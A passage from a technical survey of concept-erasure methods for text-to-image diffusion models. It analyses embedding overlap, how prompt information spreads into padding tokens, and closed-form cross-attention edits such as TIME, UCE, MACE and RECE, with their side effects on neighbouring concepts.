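Finally, vectors can be similar because of a component that every prompt has. Write the vector for concept $a$ as $x_a=m+s_a$, where $m$ is the common component and $s_a$ is specific to the concept. If the specific parts have equal length and are at right angles to $m$ and to each other, then

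$$\cos(x_a,x_b)=\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

If $m$ is twice as long as $s$, two concepts with nothing in common have a similarity of 0.8. A raw similarity therefore means little without a baseline from unrelated prompts, and subtracting the average vector first gives a fairer comparison. The start token is the extreme case because it has no specific part.

### Directions that several concepts share

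A comparison of two single vectors can miss some of the overlap, because a concept usually varies in several directions. To describe it more fully, one can collect the vectors from many prompts about the target and use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of their content. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, they span the target's subspace. The share of another vector $x$ that lies inside it is

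$$\frac{\lVert U^\top x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a target concept's vectors vary along the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and one typical vector is $(1,0,0)$. A neighbouring concept at $(0,1,1)$ has a cosine similarity of 0 with that vector, but half of the neighbour's squared length lies in the target's subspace. An edit that removes the whole subspace would also remove that half.

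The embedding of even a simple prompt contains several meaningful directions. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) applied singular value decomposition to the embedding of "A photo of car". When they moved the embedding along the leading direction, the car changed from an outdated model to a sports car. Many other objects can also be old or new, so the directions in a car's embedding may well apply to them.

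*HOSE* (2026) proposes an erasure method that projects out directions in the text embedding. It predicts that related concepts may share directions and interfere with each other when a developer erases them together, but that unrelated concepts will overlap little because the embedding space has so many dimensions. This reasoning about dimensions holds for random vectors. In the 768-dimensional text space of Stable Diffusion 1, two random directions have a cosine similarity between about −0.07 and 0.07 in 95% of cases. Text vectors are not random, because they reflect shared words and contexts and have a component in common, so researchers should measure the overlap between unrelated concepts rather than assume it is low.

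### How well similarity predicts damage

In tests by Saha and colleagues, text similarity predicted the general trend of the damage, but it is much less reliable for individual pairs, such as "large bed" and "red clock".

A single similarity cut-off between related and unrelated words doesn't work well either, because some regions of the embedding space are more crowded than others. *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by building a graph of the encoder's vocabulary. It connects two words if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.3 and rises where the similarities around a word vary more. The method then scores each word within two links of the target by how strongly it connects to the target, directly or through other words, and keeps the eight highest-scoring words as the target's cluster. For "bear", the cluster includes "grizzly" and "panda".

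The method then deletes any word in the user's prompt that is linked strongly enough to the cluster. To test the clustering step, Han and colleagues erased Snoopy without it. The FID for other characters, which compares their images before and after the erasure, rose from 0 to 426.74. Without clustering, the method evidently treated the other characters as part of the target, presumably because small similarities to many words add up.

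Clustering still doesn't separate subtypes from siblings, because a similarity score measures only how close two words are. A user who erases "bear" also wants to remove grizzlies, a subtype, but may want to keep pandas, a sibling, when erasing "grizzly". Han and colleagues present suppressing a whole cluster together as an advantage, and it may be one for "violence" or "monster".

The clearest evidence against relying on text similarity comes from FLUX, whose denoiser can evidently tie concepts together even when the text encoder separates them. Wang and colleagues applied their overlap measure to text vectors instead of the denoiser's activations. In SDXL, whose text encoders come from CLIP, nine of ten concepts had overlapping regions. In FLUX, which also uses T5, a text encoder from a language model, none of five target concepts did. Yet erasing a concept from FLUX with ESD still reduced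 the accuracy of neighbouring concepts to well under half its original level. Wang and colleagues caution that this comparison describes the two models and does not isolate the cause. Their measure may also miss forms of overlap that matter to FLUX's denoiser.

Text similarity is therefore useful for choosing which neighbours to test, but a low value is no guarantee that a concept will survive.

### How a word spreads through its prompt

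The second connection, between the words of one prompt, comes from self-attention in the text encoder. In each layer, every token collects information from other tokens. With one attention head and without the normalisation steps, a layer updates the vector $h_i$ of token $i$ to

$$h_i'=h_i+\sum_{j\le i}\beta_{ij}\,M h_j,$$

where the weights $\beta_{ij}$ add up to one and $M$ is a learned matrix. A further step then processes each token by itself. The condition $j\le i$, called the causal mask, hides all later tokens.

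In "a photo of the airplane at dawn", information about the airplane passes to "at", "dawn" and the end-of-text token, but not back to "photo". The effect builds up over the layers, because "dawn" can also get information about the airplane from "at".

Information from the words also spreads into the padding. Yu and colleagues explain that language models usually have a padding mask, which stops padding tokens from taking in information from the text, but CLIP's encoder has none. Stable Diffusion 1 extends every prompt to 77 positions by repeating the end-of-text token. "A blue bird" therefore becomes one start token, three word tokens and 73 end-of-text tokens, and each of those 73 can attend to the words.

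The end-of-text tokens are not identical. *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making images follow complex prompts, compared the first end-of-text vector with the later ones. Cosine similarity to the first vector fell along the sequence, and it fell faster for "a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog" than for either half of that prompt alone. The later tokens seem to lose some of the detail in the first.

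T5 has no causal mask, so information also flows backwards, from "airplane" to "photo". In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, which both use T5 alongside CLIP, traces of a concept can therefore appear in the embedding of any token in the prompt.

### Images from the end of the prompt

Several experiments show that these other tokens also contain information about the concept. In one, Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with that of the last end-of-text token, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. They call the concept information in the other tokens residual information, and argue that methods which edit only the target phrase miss it.

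*Padding Tone* tested this on a larger scale, with 500 prompts and ten images for each. The researchers kept only the end-of-text vector and replaced the others with vectors from a prompt made entirely of padding. The average CLIP score was nearly as high as with the full prompt, at 0.30 compared with 0.34 in SDXL and 0.31 compared with 0.33 in Stable Diffusion 2.

The CLIP score probably overstates the result, though, because CLIP's training matches images with the end-of-text vector, so the score mostly measures whatever that vector contains. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) also used BLIP-VQA. For this measure, they put a question about each part of the prompt, such as "a bird?" and "a blue bird?", to a visual question-answering model and recorded the probability of a "yes". They used 2,600 prompts with Stable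 Diffusion 1.5 and replaced some of the vectors with zeros. In the table, "closing tokens" means the end-of-text token and all the padding after it.

| Vectors kept, besides the start token | CLIP score | BLIP-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Words and closing tokens | 0.311 | 0.900 |
| Closing tokens only | 0.300 | 0.747 |
| Words only | 0.241 | 0.539 |

Removing the words lowered the CLIP score by about 4% but the BLIP-VQA score by 17%. The closing tokens hold enough information to draw roughly the right scene, but the words still supply details. Removing the closing tokens lowered both scores more. Replacing the words with random noise instead of zeros made little difference, but replacing the closing tokens with noise lowered the scores further, to 0.215 for CLIP and 0.361 for BLIP-VQA.

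Yi and colleagues also compared the influence of the two groups of tokens by exchanging the closing tokens within 3,000 pairs of prompts, so that the words of "a blue bird" might precede the closing tokens of "a brown chair". The images matched the prompt that supplied the closing tokens better than the one that supplied the words, with CLIP scores of 0.276 versus 0.236 and BLIP-VQA scores of 0.444 versus 0.333.

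The words often kept some influence over colour and texture. Yi and colleagues suggest that the closing tokens settle the image's overall shape during the first few denoising steps. After that, a noun for a different object can no longer change the shape, but a colour can still apply to whatever object is there. Consistent with this, swapping the closing tokens only in the early steps worked almost as well as swapping them throughout.

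### When the words matter more

Yu and colleagues reached the apparently opposite conclusion that word tokens influence the image more than padding does. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they masked chosen positions in the embedding of prompts such as "A photo of dog". Masking the words changed the image considerably, while masking an equal number of padding positions had almost no effect. They support this with example images, not with scores over a large set of prompts.

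The two studies mostly differ in what they compare. Yu and colleagues compared a few words with equally few padding tokens and found that the words mattered more. Yi and colleagues compared all the words with all the closing tokens and found that the closing tokens mattered more. Both findings can be true because a short prompt has far more closing tokens than words. "A photo of dog" has four words and 72 closing tokens, and a word can easily matter more than one padding token but less than seventy combined.

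Other results from both studies support this explanation. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt so that fewer closing tokens fitted after them, the images shifted back towards what the words described. The earliest closing tokens also had more influence than later ones. Yu and colleagues found the same decline with distance. A dog still appeared in the picture when they masked positions 40 to 76 or positions 1 to 5. Positions 1 to 5 should cover all four words and the first end-of-text token, so the padding alone could still produce the dog. The dog disappeared only when the mask extended to position 11.

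Yu and colleagues describe the words as carrying an image's content and the padding as carrying its style. When they replaced the padding of "A waterfall between the mountains" with padding from a description of a cartoon style, they got a cartoon of the same scene. In Yi and colleagues' tests, however, new closing tokens usually changed the object itself. The results probably differ because Yi and colleagues' prompts named competing objects, whereas a description of a style may not name any object that could replace the waterfall.

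Padding does not have this role in every model, and it has almost no effect in Stable Diffusion 2. Version 1 pads with copies of the end-of-text token, which CLIP was trained to use as a summary, and this may explain why its padding carries more meaning. Padding also carries meaning in models whose developers trained the text encoder together with the image generator. In one such model from the *Padding Tone* experiments, built on the language model LLaMA, the first fifth of the padding alone gave a CLIP score of 0.30, while the second and third fifths gave 0.23 and 0.17.

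FLUX's text encoder leaves the padding almost empty, but its denoiser later writes visual information into the padding as it updates the text vectors. *Padding Tone* kept only the padding and replaced the words before every attention layer. The resulting images had a similarity of 0.72 to those from the full prompt, compared with 0.46 when clean padding replaced everything. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone gave an image that had a cozy style but did not match the rest of the prompt well.

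In Stable Diffusion, changing the vector of a target concept's name is often not enough to erase the concept. When "dog" is masked, a dog appears in the picture anyway because the rest of the prompt still describes one.

### MACE's closed-form refinement

Lu and colleagues designed the first stage of their method, MACE, to clear these traces. It changes the key and value projections so that the other words in a prompt behave as if the target had never been there. Their illustration erases "airplane" with "sky" as the replacement. (In their experiments, "airplane" became "ground", which they drew at random from a set of generic concepts.)

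Take the prompt "a photo of the airplane at dawn". The method also encodes "a photo of the sky at dawn" and compares the words that the two prompts have in common. Let $e_i^f$ be the vector of such a word beside "airplane", and $e_i^g$ the vector of the same word beside "sky". The new key matrix $W_k'$ should turn the first vector into the key that the original matrix gives the second. So "dawn" beside an airplane gets the key of "dawn" beside the sky. The full objective is

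$$\min_{W_k'}\;\sum_{i}\lVert W_k'e_i^f-W_ke_i^g\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert W_k'e_j^p-W_ke_j^p\rVert^2 .$$

The vectors $e_j^p$ come from text that should keep its meaning, by default captions from the COCO collection. Developers can also add specific concepts to protect, with a separate weight. The method treats the value matrix in the same way.

The objective has an exact solution, which one can write as a change to the original matrix:

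$$W_k'-W_k=W_k\Big[\sum_i(e_i^g-e_i^f)(e_i^f)^\top\Big]A^{-1},$$

$$A=\sum_i e_i^f(e_i^f)^\top+\lambda\sum_j e_j^p(e_j^p)^\top .$$

The inverse exists if the vectors span the space, and Lu and colleagues expect them to because the COCO captions supply so many.

In CLIP, a word's vector does not depend on the words after it, so the words in "a photo of the" have the same vectors before "airplane" as before "sky". For these words, $e_i^g-e_i^f$ is zero, so they contribute nothing to the bracket. They appear only in $A$, where they act like extra retained vectors. The change comes entirely from "at", "dawn" and any closing tokens that the developer includes.

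Lu and colleagues leave the target's own key out of the objective to avoid harming other concepts that involve the same phrase. The formula does not guarantee that this key stays unchanged, although they describe it that way. "Airplane" passes through the same matrix as "dawn", so its key will usually change slightly unless the retained vectors keep it fixed. At a later stage, MACE removes the information in the name itself with a low-rank module for each concept.

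### How the refinement can affect other prompts

The words that accompany an airplane also appear in prompts that have nothing to do with airplanes. For any token with vector $x$, the refinement changes the key by

$$W_k\sum_i(e_i^g-e_i^f)\,\big[(e_i^f)^\top A^{-1}x\big].$$

The number in square brackets measures how strongly $x$ resembles a word beside the target, after allowing for the retained vectors. Suppose $x$ is "dawn" in "a beach at dawn". If the number for "dawn" is close to 1 and the numbers for the other words are small, the key for $x$ moves by roughly the full difference between "dawn" beside "sky" and "dawn" beside "airplane". The edit then subtracts traces of an airplane from a word that had none, and adds traces of sky. Retained captions that use "dawn" in similar ways would reduce the effect.

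Editing the closing tokens risks affecting unrelated images, because these tokens appear in every prompt. Their vectors differ from prompt to prompt, which gives an edit some chance of separating them, but they may also share a large component. An edit that acts on this shared component would change every image, so a selective edit has to rely on the remaining differences between, say, the closing tokens of "an airplane" and "a helicopter". Those differences may be slight when the concepts are similar.

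The start token is just as important and easier to protect. Its vector contains no information about the prompt and is always the same, so a developer can protect it in every prompt with a single retained vector. Yet in Yu and colleagues' tests, masking it was the only single-token change that altered the overall image, and Yi and colleagues found that it receives more than 90% of the cross-attention weight on average in Stable Diffusion 1.5. An edit that altered its value would therefore affect all images, including those from an empty prompt.

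Lu and colleagues tested MACE's refinement, which edits the other words, on its own by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checking 100 others they wanted to keep. A face-recognition program still identified the erased celebrities in 68% of images, down from 96%, while accuracy for the retained celebrities fell from 94% to 85%. The refinement thus made the retained celebrities harder to recognise while leaving most of the targets recognisable, as one would expect if the names still held much of the information.

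The test does not show how much of that nine-point loss came from shared words, because the retained celebrities' names may also have vectors similar to those of the erased names. Lu and colleagues used the same five templates for both groups, and two of them place words after the name ("in an official photo" and "at a public event"). Separate scores for each template would help settle the question, because if shared words are a large part of the problem, retained celebrities should lose more accuracy on those two templates than on "a portrait of" followed by a name.

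*RealEra* faces a similar trade-off when it tries to catch both phrases associated with the target and traces of the target in later tokens. It adds small random changes to the vectors of the target and the tokens after it, within set limits on distance and cosine similarity, and trains the model to treat the changed vectors like the replacement concept. But *RealEra* reports that mapping many associated concepts to one replacement was too strict and harmed image generation.

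Han and colleagues avoid having to edit traces of the target in other tokens. *GrOCE* deletes the words in the target's cluster from the prompt and runs the text encoder again on the shortened prompt, so the later tokens never absorb the target. A prompt that loses no words gives exactly the same image as before, which explains the FID of 0 for Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu after the method erases Snoopy. A close neighbour is not protected if it falls into the target's cluster, because the method then deletes its name too.

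## Closed-form edits of the key and value projections

Keys and values are linear functions of the text vectors, so a short formula gives the exact effect of editing a projection matrix on the key or value of every other word. The formula shows which concepts an edit disturbs in a given layer, but not how visibly an image will change. It also explains why a list of retained concepts can protect some unlisted concepts and harm others.

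### TIME

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) introduced the first such edit for text-to-image models, TIME, in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They designed it to change a model's defaults for details that a prompt leaves out, such as the colour of roses, rather than to erase anything. The developer supplies a source prompt ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt ("a pack of blue roses"). TIME pairs the words that both prompts contain and drops "blue". The vector for "roses" in the destination prompt still carries information about "blue", because "blue" comes before it.

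Let $c_i$ be the vector of a word in the source prompt and $a_i$ the vector of the same word in the destination prompt. For each key or value matrix $W$, TIME finds the new matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert W'c_i-Wa_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term gives each source word the output that its partner had before the edit. The second, called a ridge term, adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix and penalises them with weight $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

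$$W'\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)=W\Big(\sum_i a_ic_i^\top+\lambda I\Big),$$

and subtracting $W(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\lambda I)$ from both sides gives the change itself:

$$W'-W=W\Big[\sum_i(a_i-c_i)c_i^\top\Big]\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists whenever $\lambda$ is positive. MACE's refinement has the same form, with a term computed from retained captions in place of $\lambda I$. The key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4's 16 cross-attention layers hold 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters. TIME edits all of these matrices in about 0.4 seconds.

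### How far another word moves

An erasure of a single vector $c$ with replacement $a$ leaves one term in each sum. Multiplying $c$ by $cc^\top+\lambda I$ only stretches it by a factor of $\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2$, so multiplying it by the inverse shrinks it by the same factor. The output for any other vector $x$ therefore changes by

$$(W'-W)\,x=W(a-c)\,\frac{c\cdot x}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

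Here $W(a-c)$ is the full move from the target's old output to the replacement's, and the fraction is the share of that move that $x$ receives. The outputs for all words move along the same line and differ only in how far they move.

The share grows with the inner product $c\cdot x$, so words with vectors close to the target vector move nearly as far as the target does. A word at right angles to the target doesn't move, and a word with a negative inner product moves away from the replacement.

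The size of the move also depends on the distance between the replacement and the target after both vectors are multiplied by $W$. A nearby replacement makes $W(a-c)$ short, which fits Bui and colleagues' finding that closely related replacements do the least damage. A broader category such as "dog" may be further from "English springer" by this measure than another breed is, which could explain why broader categories did less well in their tests.

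Raising $\lambda$ in a single-vector edit weakens the erasure and the spillover by the same factor, so the edit does not become more selective. The ratio of a neighbour's move to the target's is $(c\cdot x)/\lVert c\rVert^2$, which does not depend on $\lambda$.

### What TIME did to neighbouring prompts

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 104 edits, such as making dogs green. Each edit came with five related prompts that should also change, such as "a puppy" and "a bulldog", and five neighbouring prompts that should not, such as "a cat" and "a wolf". They used CLIP to judge the images. The new attribute appeared in 69% of the edited models' images for related prompts. For neighbouring prompts, the share of images without the new attribute fell from 90% to 68%. On COCO captions, the CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88, and FID improved slightly.

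In a smaller test with eight edits, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 improved the neighbours' score only from 65% to 75%, while success on the related prompts fell from 68% to 33%. The formula predicts this kind of poor trade-off.

When the researchers applied 82 edits at once, the neighbours' score was 47%. This may be because, under the formula, each edit also shifts every word that overlaps with its target by a small fraction of the target's own shift, so a word near several targets receives several of these shifts.

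They also used TIME to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of 35 professions. Editing "software developer" to produce more women also produced more female CEOs. Professions with the same gender stereotype tended to influence each other more. On a scale from 0 (equal numbers) to 1 (all one gender), the average imbalance fell from 0.57 to 0.28 when they edited each profession separately, but only to 0.48 when they edited all of them together. The joint edit used one value of $\lambda$ for every profession, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The separate edits needed values from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to 1,000,000 for "clerk", so they required the extensive tuning that Kim and Qi credit closed-form methods with avoiding.

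The example of doctors and teachers from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues works the same way. The two words presumably have a positive inner product, because both name professions and appear in similar sentences, so part of the change from "doctor" to "female doctor" also affects "teacher". The example is hypothetical. Developers and CEOs are better evidence, because the effect on teachers would be hard to see in practice: about 85% of the teachers the unedited model generated in Orgad and colleagues' tests were already women.

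### UCE adds a list of retained concepts

UCE addresses this by naming the concepts that should stay put. If $E$ is the set of targets and $P$ the set of retained vectors $p_j$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W'c_i-Wa_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert W'p_j-Wp_j\rVert^2 .$$

The solution again has the form of a change to the original matrix:

$$W'-W=W\Big[\sum_{i\in E}(a_i-c_i)c_i^\top\Big]M^{-1},\qquad M=\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}p_jp_j^\top .$$

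$M$ has an inverse only if the vectors span the whole embedding space. Gandikota and colleagues guarantee this by also retaining one vector along each coordinate axis. With suitable scaling, these extra vectors add $\lambda I$ to $M$, which is the ridge term from TIME. TIME is thus the special case of UCE in which the developer retains only these vectors, which protects every direction equally. *SPEED* gives separate weights to the erasure, retention and ridge terms.

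When a target's name has several tokens, UCE matches only the name's last token to the replacement's last token. The method does not otherwise depend on the rest of the network, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that it works in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

With one target, the share that a vector $x$ receives is now $c^\top M^{-1}x$. This equals $r\cdot x$, where the fixed direction $r=M^{-1}c$ determines how strongly each word responds to the edit. Without a retained list, $r$ points along the target, and adding retained vectors tilts it away from them.

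### When protecting one neighbour harms another

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the tilt. The target is $c=(1,0)$, its neighbours are $x=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $y=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, and $\lambda=0.1$. All three vectors have length 1, and both neighbours have an inner product of 0.8 with the target. The table gives the share of the move $W(a-c)$ that each vector receives.

| Vector | Nothing retained | $x$ retained |
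|---|---|---|
| Target $c$ | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Neighbour $x$ | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Neighbour $y$ | 0.73 | 1.15 |

The first column is $1/1.1$ for the target and $0.8/1.1$ for the neighbours. Adding $x$ to the retained set protects $x$ well, but $y$ then moves further than the target.

The second column follows from the Sherman-Morrison identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a single product $xx^\top$. Write $A=cc^\top+\lambda I$ for the matrix before $x$ joins the list. Then

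$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

Let $s(z)=c^\top A^{-1}z$ be the old share of any vector $z$. Multiplying the identity by $c^\top$ on the left and $z$ on the right gives the new share:

$$s_{\text{new}}(z)=s(z)-s(x)\,\frac{x^\top A^{-1}z}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

In the example, $A$ is diagonal with entries 1.1 and 0.1, so $x^\top A^{-1}x=0.64/1.1+0.36/0.1=4.18$. For the other neighbour, the second coordinates have opposite signs, so $x^\top A^{-1}y=0.64/1.1-0.36/0.1=-3.02$. The new shares are

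$$x:\;0.727-0.727\times\tfrac{4.18}{5.18}=0.14,\qquad y:\;0.727+0.727\times\tfrac{3.02}{5.18}=1.15 .$$

This happens because the direction $r$ changes from $(0.91,\,0)$ to $(0.81,\,-0.84)$. The edit must still act on the target but hardly at all on $x$, so the second coordinate of $r$ becomes negative, which cancels the response of $x$ and adds to the response of $y$.

The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because two neighbours can differ from the target only along the one remaining axis, in either the same direction or opposite directions. With a third coordinate, $y$ could be $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$, which differs from the target in a way unrelated to how $x$ differs. Its share would then fall slightly when $x$ is retained, from 0.73 to 0.65. A neighbour more similar to $x$ would benefit more. In the 768 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1's text vectors, the harmful case requires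 two neighbours that differ from the target in roughly opposite ways. Male and female versions of a profession would be a natural place to look for it.

The target's share also drops, from 0.91 to 0.81, because the target overlaps with the retained neighbour. *Erasing More Than Intended?* found a similar effect in images, where cats began to reappear as the researchers retained more cat-like animals.

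Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove a general version of this result for edits with a single target. They show that a retained vector $p$ moves at least $\kappa$ times as far as the target if

$$c^\top M^{-1}p\;\ge\;\kappa\;c^\top M^{-1}c,\qquad \kappa>0.$$

With one target, the exact figure is the ratio of the two shares, which is $0.14/0.81=0.17$ for $x$ in the example. Zhang and colleagues compare UCE to fitting a line through a cloud of points, where the best line may miss any particular point. Adding a concept to the retained list reduces its error but may not eliminate it. Null-space methods such as SPEED instead constrain the edit to have almost no effect on the listed concepts.

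### UCE on ten dissimilar objects

Gandikota and colleagues tested object erasure on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They erased one class at a time without retaining any other concepts, generated 500 images per class and counted how often a classifier's top prediction was correct.

| | Erased class (%) | Other nine classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| UCE | 2.6 | 79.8 |
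| ESD-u | 12.6 | 63.2 |

On these figures, UCE erased more than ESD-u. Accuracy on the other classes rose for nine of the ten erasures and fell only when "chain saw" was erased, from 79.6% to 76.1%.

The choice of classes favors the method, though. The classes are tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute, and no two are closely related. Without a retained list, UCE is essentially TIME, whose spillover onto another concept depends on that concept's inner product with the target. These classes probably overlap less than most pairs that a user would worry about. Orgad and colleagues found that the same kind of edit, applied to dogs, clearly damaged images of cats and wolves.

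Later tests with closer neighbours also found damage from UCE, such as the sharp fall in accuracy for "sheep" after the erasure of "goat".

UCE and ESD-u differ in where they edit the model as well as how they compute the edit, because ESD-u leaves cross-attention unchanged. The table therefore cannot show how much of UCE's advantage comes from the closed form.

### Erasing hundreds of artists

UCE was meant to handle many targets at once. In the main test of this, Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 artists, erasing some in each run and retaining the rest. The model's images still matched COCO captions fairly well after 100 erasures, but the model had largely broken down by 500. They conclude that a model may need to retain a minimum number of artists to keep its general abilities.

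The algebra suggests another explanation, based on the component that all text vectors share. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that any two have an inner product of 0.8, however unrelated they are. Let $N$ be the total number of erased and retained vectors, with $\lambda=0.1$ as before. A vector on neither list then receives from each erased target a share of

$$\frac{0.8}{0.3+0.8N}.$$

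If the developer erases one concept and retains nothing, $N=1$ and the share is 0.73, so the edit disturbs every word in the vocabulary. With ten retained concepts the share falls to 0.09, and with a hundred it falls to 0.01, while the target still makes 67% of its move. A long list of retained concepts therefore also protects concepts that are not on it, because keeping that many outputs fixed means the edit has to depend on what is specific to the target rather than on what all the vectors have in common.

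Another experiment by Gandikota and colleagues supports this. They erased ten artists, varied the number retained, and examined images in the styles of 100 artists on neither list. These images changed less as the retained list grew, and hardly changed once it contained 500 or more artists.

Erasing many concepts reverses the benefit. If $k$ of the $N$ vectors are targets, their small effects on an unlisted word add up to about $k/N$ of an average move. With 1,000 artists in total, that is about a tenth after 100 erasures and half after 500. When all 1,000 are targets, every word in every prompt makes roughly the full average move towards the replacement, "art".

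Real text vectors don't all overlap equally, so these numbers are only a guide. The Imagenette results suggest that unrelated nouns overlap by less than 0.8, or that objects stay recognisable after a fairly large shift. The CLIP score changed little up to 100 erasures but collapsed by 500, a more abrupt decline than $k/N$ would suggest.

The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because every additional erasure also removed an artist from the retained list. Erasing 500 artists while retaining several thousand other concepts would help tell them apart. The model should keep working if the ratio matters most, but break down if it needs a critical mass of artists.

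### RECE's repeated edits

UCE often leaves the erased concept recoverable. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) used UCE to erase "nudity", after which the word produced landscapes and other unrelated images. But they could still compute a different text vector that made the edited model produce nude images.

Their method, RECE, looks for a vector $c'$ whose outputs under the edited matrices match the target's outputs under the original ones. With the sum running over all key and value matrices, it minimises

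$$\sum_l\lVert W_l'c'-W_lc\rVert^2+\eta\lVert c'\rVert^2,$$

which has the exact solution

$$c'=\Big(\eta I+\sum_l W_l'^\top W_l'\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_l W_l'^\top W_l\Big)c .$$

RECE then erases $c'$ with the UCE formula, computes a new $c'$ from the newly edited matrices, and repeats. For nudity, it runs three rounds, and the whole edit takes about three seconds.

It may seem surprising that one vector can undo the edit in all the layers at once. The reason is that the direction $r$ depends only on the text vectors and not on $W$. UCE therefore multiplies every matrix on the right by the same factor, $I+(a-c)r^\top$. If that factor has an inverse, a single vector restores the old keys and values everywhere. For one target it is

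$$c'=c+t\,(c-a),\qquad t=\frac{r\cdot c}{1-r\cdot c+r\cdot a}.$$

This vector exaggerates the difference between the target and the replacement. If the replacement is as close to the target as the neighbours were in the two-dimensional example, $t$ is about 1.1 and $c'$ is roughly $2.1c-1.1a$.

Each round thus adds a new direction to suppress. The first round does not shift a concept orthogonal to the original target. If that concept is related to the replacement, the second round usually will, because $c'$ contains the replacement with a negative sign. After several rounds, a concept remains unshifted only if its vector is orthogonal to all the suppressed directions or if the separate shifts cancel.

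When Gong and colleagues left out the penalty on the length of $c'$, the model struggled to draw unrelated concepts. They prove that the extra edit would change nothing if $c'$ were zero, so they keep it short. A larger $\eta$ improved the CLIP score on COCO captions and reduced the change in the images. They stopped the nudity edit after three rounds because the vectors found later no longer produced nudity, and erasing them would only have harmed other images.

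With these precautions, the average side effects look small. The model edited with RECE produced 66 exposed body parts on a set of risky prompts, compared with 186 for UCE and 646 for the original model. Its CLIP score on COCO captions was 30.95, compared with 31.26 for UCE. Erasing Van Gogh's style changed other artists' images by an average LPIPS of 0.08 with RECE and 0.05 with UCE.

On Imagenette, accuracy for the other classes averaged 78.5% with RECE, 1.3 points below UCE. But for five of the ten target classes in that average, RECE made no edit because UCE had already reduced the target's accuracy to zero. The table shows accuracies in percent for the other five.

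| Erased class | Target, UCE | Target, RECE | Other classes, UCE | Other classes, RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 8.4 | 2.0 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| English springer | 0.2 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| Garbage truck | 14.8 | 0.0 | 78.7 | 65.4 |
| Golf ball | 0.8 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Parachute | 1.4 | 0.9 | 77.4 | 79.1 |

Almost all the loss comes from "garbage truck", where removing the last 15% of recognisable trucks lowered the other classes' scores by 13 points. Gong and colleagues had used a weaker length penalty for this class because UCE had trouble erasing it. They used the same penalty for "church", but the other classes' scores did not fall. A second edit to erase a difficult concept can evidently harm other classes substantially, but it doesn't always.

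The other classes here are still unrelated objects. Side effects were clearer in tests with a wider range of concepts. RECE damaged SEE's preserved concepts more than UCE did, and damaged the neighbouring concepts in Wang and colleagues' tests much more.

Artistic styles in SDXL follow the same pattern. When *Empty SPACE* erased Van Gogh's and Monet's styles together, CLIP still detected Van Gogh's style in 82% of images after UCE and in 70% after RECE. Detection of Picasso's style, which was not a target, stayed at 100% with UCE but fell to 76% with RECE.

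UCE preserved other concepts well in SDXL partly because it erased so little. *Empty SPACE* attributes the weak erasure to the size of the model, whose key and value matrices have 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The ridge term spreads tiny changes over all of them, so the paper's method, SPACE, adds a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. With Van Gogh as the only target, SPACE reduced recognition of his style to 72%, compared with 86% for UCE. But it also reduced recognition of Picasso's style to 58% and of Warhol's from 98% to 74%. An edit that leaves fewer nonzero weights can still affect just as many concepts, because all concepts pass through the weights that remain.

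### Edits that arrive one at a time

UCE's artist tests computed all the erasures together, but in practice erasure requests arrive over months. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time and checked 100 others whom the edits should not have affected. The table gives the results after the last edit.

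| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0 | 70.6 | 26.52 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.15 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.28 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 22.14 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 26.24 |

With UCE and RECE, the model could no longer generate any of the celebrities or follow ordinary captions. UCE had performed much better in a joint edit of 100 artists, but the two tests used different concepts and retained sets, so the order of the edits may not be the only cause of the difference.

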